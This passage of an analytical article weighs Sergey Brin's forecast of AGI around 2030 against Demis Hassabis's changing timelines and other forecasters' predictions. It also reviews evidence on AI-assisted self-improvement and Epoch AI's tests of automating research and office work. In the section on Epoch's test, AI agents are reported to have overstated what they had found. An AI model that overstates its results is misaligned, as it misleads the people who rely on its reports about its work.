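Axios emphasized that both men gave a date around 2030, and noted that predictions across the industry ranged from two years to ten, or 2027 to 2035 counting from May 2025. Brin's deadline was four years and seven months away, on the early side of that range but well within it.

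VentureBeat was more dramatic, writing that Google had quietly "declared war" in the race to build AGI. It contrasted Brin's ambition with Hassabis's caution and suggested that competitors might speed up in response.

The Hard Fork hosts disagreed about how seriously Google took AGI. Kevin Roose thought the company was becoming "AGI-pilled", slang for taking AGI seriously as something real and near. He said people at Google would chuckle when he asked about AGI a few years earlier. Casey Newton thought Google's products showed that it was still working out how to plug AI into "Google shape holes". Both could be right, since products can take longer to change than executives' views. Hassabis, a guest on the same episode, thought "AGI-pilled" was maybe the right word.

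AI safety researchers are almost absent from this coverage. One of the Hard Fork hosts mentioned a safety specialist who was "a little bit worried", but about AlphaEvolve, not Brin's date. Sceptics had more to say about Hassabis. In June, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, described his claim that AGI would let people start colonizing the galaxy in 2030 as extraordinary. Brin made no such claim, and critics had little to dispute in a one-word forecast that came without a definition or reasons.

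### Had Google said this before?

VentureBeat wrote that no Google executive had explicitly said they intended to win the AGI race until Brin said that Gemini would be the first AGI. But Brin was not strictly an executive, and he had said similar things before.

In early 2024, when Google was testing Gemini 1.5 Pro, Brin took questions at AGI House. Asked whether he wanted to build AGI, he replied, "Yeah, absolutely," according to the transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*. Wanting to build AGI is different from intending to build it first. But in his February 2025 memo, Brin described a race and said Google had everything it needed to win, and the press reported the memo nearly three months before I/O. VentureBeat's claim therefore holds only if a board member counts as an executive and a leaked memo doesn't count as a statement.

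Google had already been linked to the date in April 2025, when Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, ran the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030".

### How early was Brin's date?

In The Big Interview's *Demis Hassabis on the future of work in the age of AI*, recorded about 15 years into DeepMind's 20-year plan, the interviewer told Hassabis that some of his peers at other companies expected AGI in two or three years. Hassabis replied that there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years.

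Brin's remark about the fine line suggests a date much nearer to Hassabis's than these peers' dates are. His answer of "before" doesn't show this on its own, because someone who expected AGI in 2027 would have told Kantrowitz the same thing.

The two men's forecasts are also much closer to each other than to that of Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain. Ng thinks AGI is decades away, according to Fast Company's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026).

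### Hassabis crosses the line

A year after the exchange, Hassabis's forecast had barely changed. He told Axios in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though he now saw 2029 as a possibility. He had just ended the main presentation at that year's I/O by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He admitted to Axios that he had chosen a slightly provocative phrase to make governments and economists pay attention. He explained in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in", so the phrase was not a new forecast.

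In October, Hassabis gave a new forecast, telling the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala reported the interview in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), also traced his earlier estimates from that year. The table converts his forecasts into calendar dates.

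| When he spoke | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Just after 2030 | 2030 or 2031 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's October range falls entirely before 2030, so if Kantrowitz repeated his question today, Hassabis would have to give Brin's answer. Between June and October, the midpoint of his range moved about 14 months earlier, although he spoke in round numbers and gave no probability for the October range.

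His reasons for changing his mind are less clear. 澎湃新闻 linked the new date partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, which raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. That progress would be weak evidence, because drug design is only one of the fields AGI has to cover. He gave Axios a more relevant explanation in May, saying that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path and that AI agents were starting to work.

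Changing jobs in August may have freed him to give an earlier date, but he had already started to shift his range in May.

Hassabis's standard for AGI remained high. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, joked that the AGI next door had arrived a month earlier, and that Hassabis must mean something else by the word. The article describes the "Einstein test" Hassabis proposed in February 2026, which resembles the test he had described to Fridman but requires only the results Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity. The earlier version also included general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, so the newer test may be slightly easier to pass.

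Brin has since said less about when AGI will arrive. At AGI House in June 2026, he told the audience he was "deep into self-improvement game", according to Search Engine Journal, but he did not repeat his 2025 forecast or give a new one.

### Where other forecasters stand

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", and his company expects that its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected these statements in August. They make Brin's date look cautious, but none of them gives a date for AGI. It is also hard to see how anyone could check whether the singularity has begun.

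The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes predictions that are easier to check. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. In November 2026, all the group's forecasters said it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

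They changed their forecasts because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, so AI alone would multiply the pace by about 1.7. That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, which many readers had considered extreme.

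A superhuman AI researcher would satisfy most versions of Brin's definition of AGI, but it might not satisfy Hassabis's, since it could be unable to cook a meal or write a good symphony.

### Is AI improving itself?

According to Ben's Bites, Brin said at AGI House in early 2024, before he made the prediction, that he was already using Gemini to work on its own code, with human help. He said he had not yet seen a complex piece of code improve itself repeatedly.

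By October 2026 he thought this was beginning to change. Discussing Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model, he said the company was starting down the path of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one. Google's researchers and models were working together on the next version. Vihan Jain, who leads this work for Gemini, wrote that teams refining new models had begun asking for time with Argon instead of more chips. 凤凰网科技's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) summarised both statements from a Business Insider report.

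Google was more restrained in its safety report on the same model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. 凤凰网科技 reported that AI agents wrote most of the code Google put into use, but a person still had to review each change.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was a major reason Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AI now helps to design models, produce training data and find bugs, under human oversight. Four releases in five weeks is fast, but a company can also release models faster by splitting its work across more releases.

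In a more direct test, the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing it, but they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. Their best method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents also tended to overstate what they had found.

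This is only one method, and another might have been easier or harder to match. The result still seems to conflict with METR's estimate, because AI is apparently making AI research much faster despite being poor at inventing training methods.

AI can speed up research even if people still have all the important ideas. Suppose AI did 41% of the work in a research project instantly, while people did the other 59% at their old pace. The project would take 59% as long, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Real projects are more complicated, because AI can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

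Whether Brin's prediction has already come true by his own definition therefore depends on how much help the AI may have. He could reasonably say it has if the AI only has to contribute a great deal to its successor, but it has not if the AI must build its successor alone. Humans still choose the research goals, as Axios noted in August. In October, Brin himself described a process that was starting. According to 凤凰网科技, researchers interviewed for a report that month by the company Gladstone AI, most of them from leading AI companies, expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

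### Can AI do ordinary people's jobs?

Under the broader definition, an AGI must be able to do anything a person can. Epoch AI tested part of this on its own staff's work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, then graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described a test of six models on 11 tasks. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Mantell and Stewart concluded that AI could "not yet" do the staff's jobs.

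A score of 65% is less useful than it sounds if somebody has to find and fix the other 35%. But Brin's deadline is three years away. In an earlier experiment, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed every task. Hong and colleagues recalled that Ho did not expect this to still be true by the end of the decade, which is almost exactly Brin's deadline.

These were also all tasks that people do at a computer, so a model could pass every one and still be unable to do physical work such as repairing a sink. Hassabis wants a system so consistent that experts need months to find an obvious flaw, but the best models in Epoch's test missed about a third of the requirements.

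### Can AI invent?

Hassabis also required originality, and he ranked posing an important conjecture well above proving one. By that standard, an AI that proved a famous conjecture would still not meet the requirement, because a person had posed it.

The distinction is blurry, because mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to solve an old problem, and some of those concepts turn out to matter more than the problem did. An AI that can do this does more than answer other people's questions.

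In Epoch AI's test, agents fell far short of a training method invented by people, which is some evidence that AI still lagged in originality. In the October interview, Hassabis still said that AGI, unlike current models, would reason consistently and offer original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

### Brin's other bets

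Brin expected algorithms to matter more than computing power, but Hassabis's later comments suggest that the two are hard to separate. In April 2026 he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, 澎湃新闻 reported, and in May he told Fast Company that "there's never enough compute for the ideas that you have". Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips also slows the search for better algorithms.

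Brin intended Gemini to be the first AGI, which looks more doubtful than his date but less doubtful than it did in the summer. In October Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart wrote that Gemini had not been so close to the frontier since February, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were still ahead of it.
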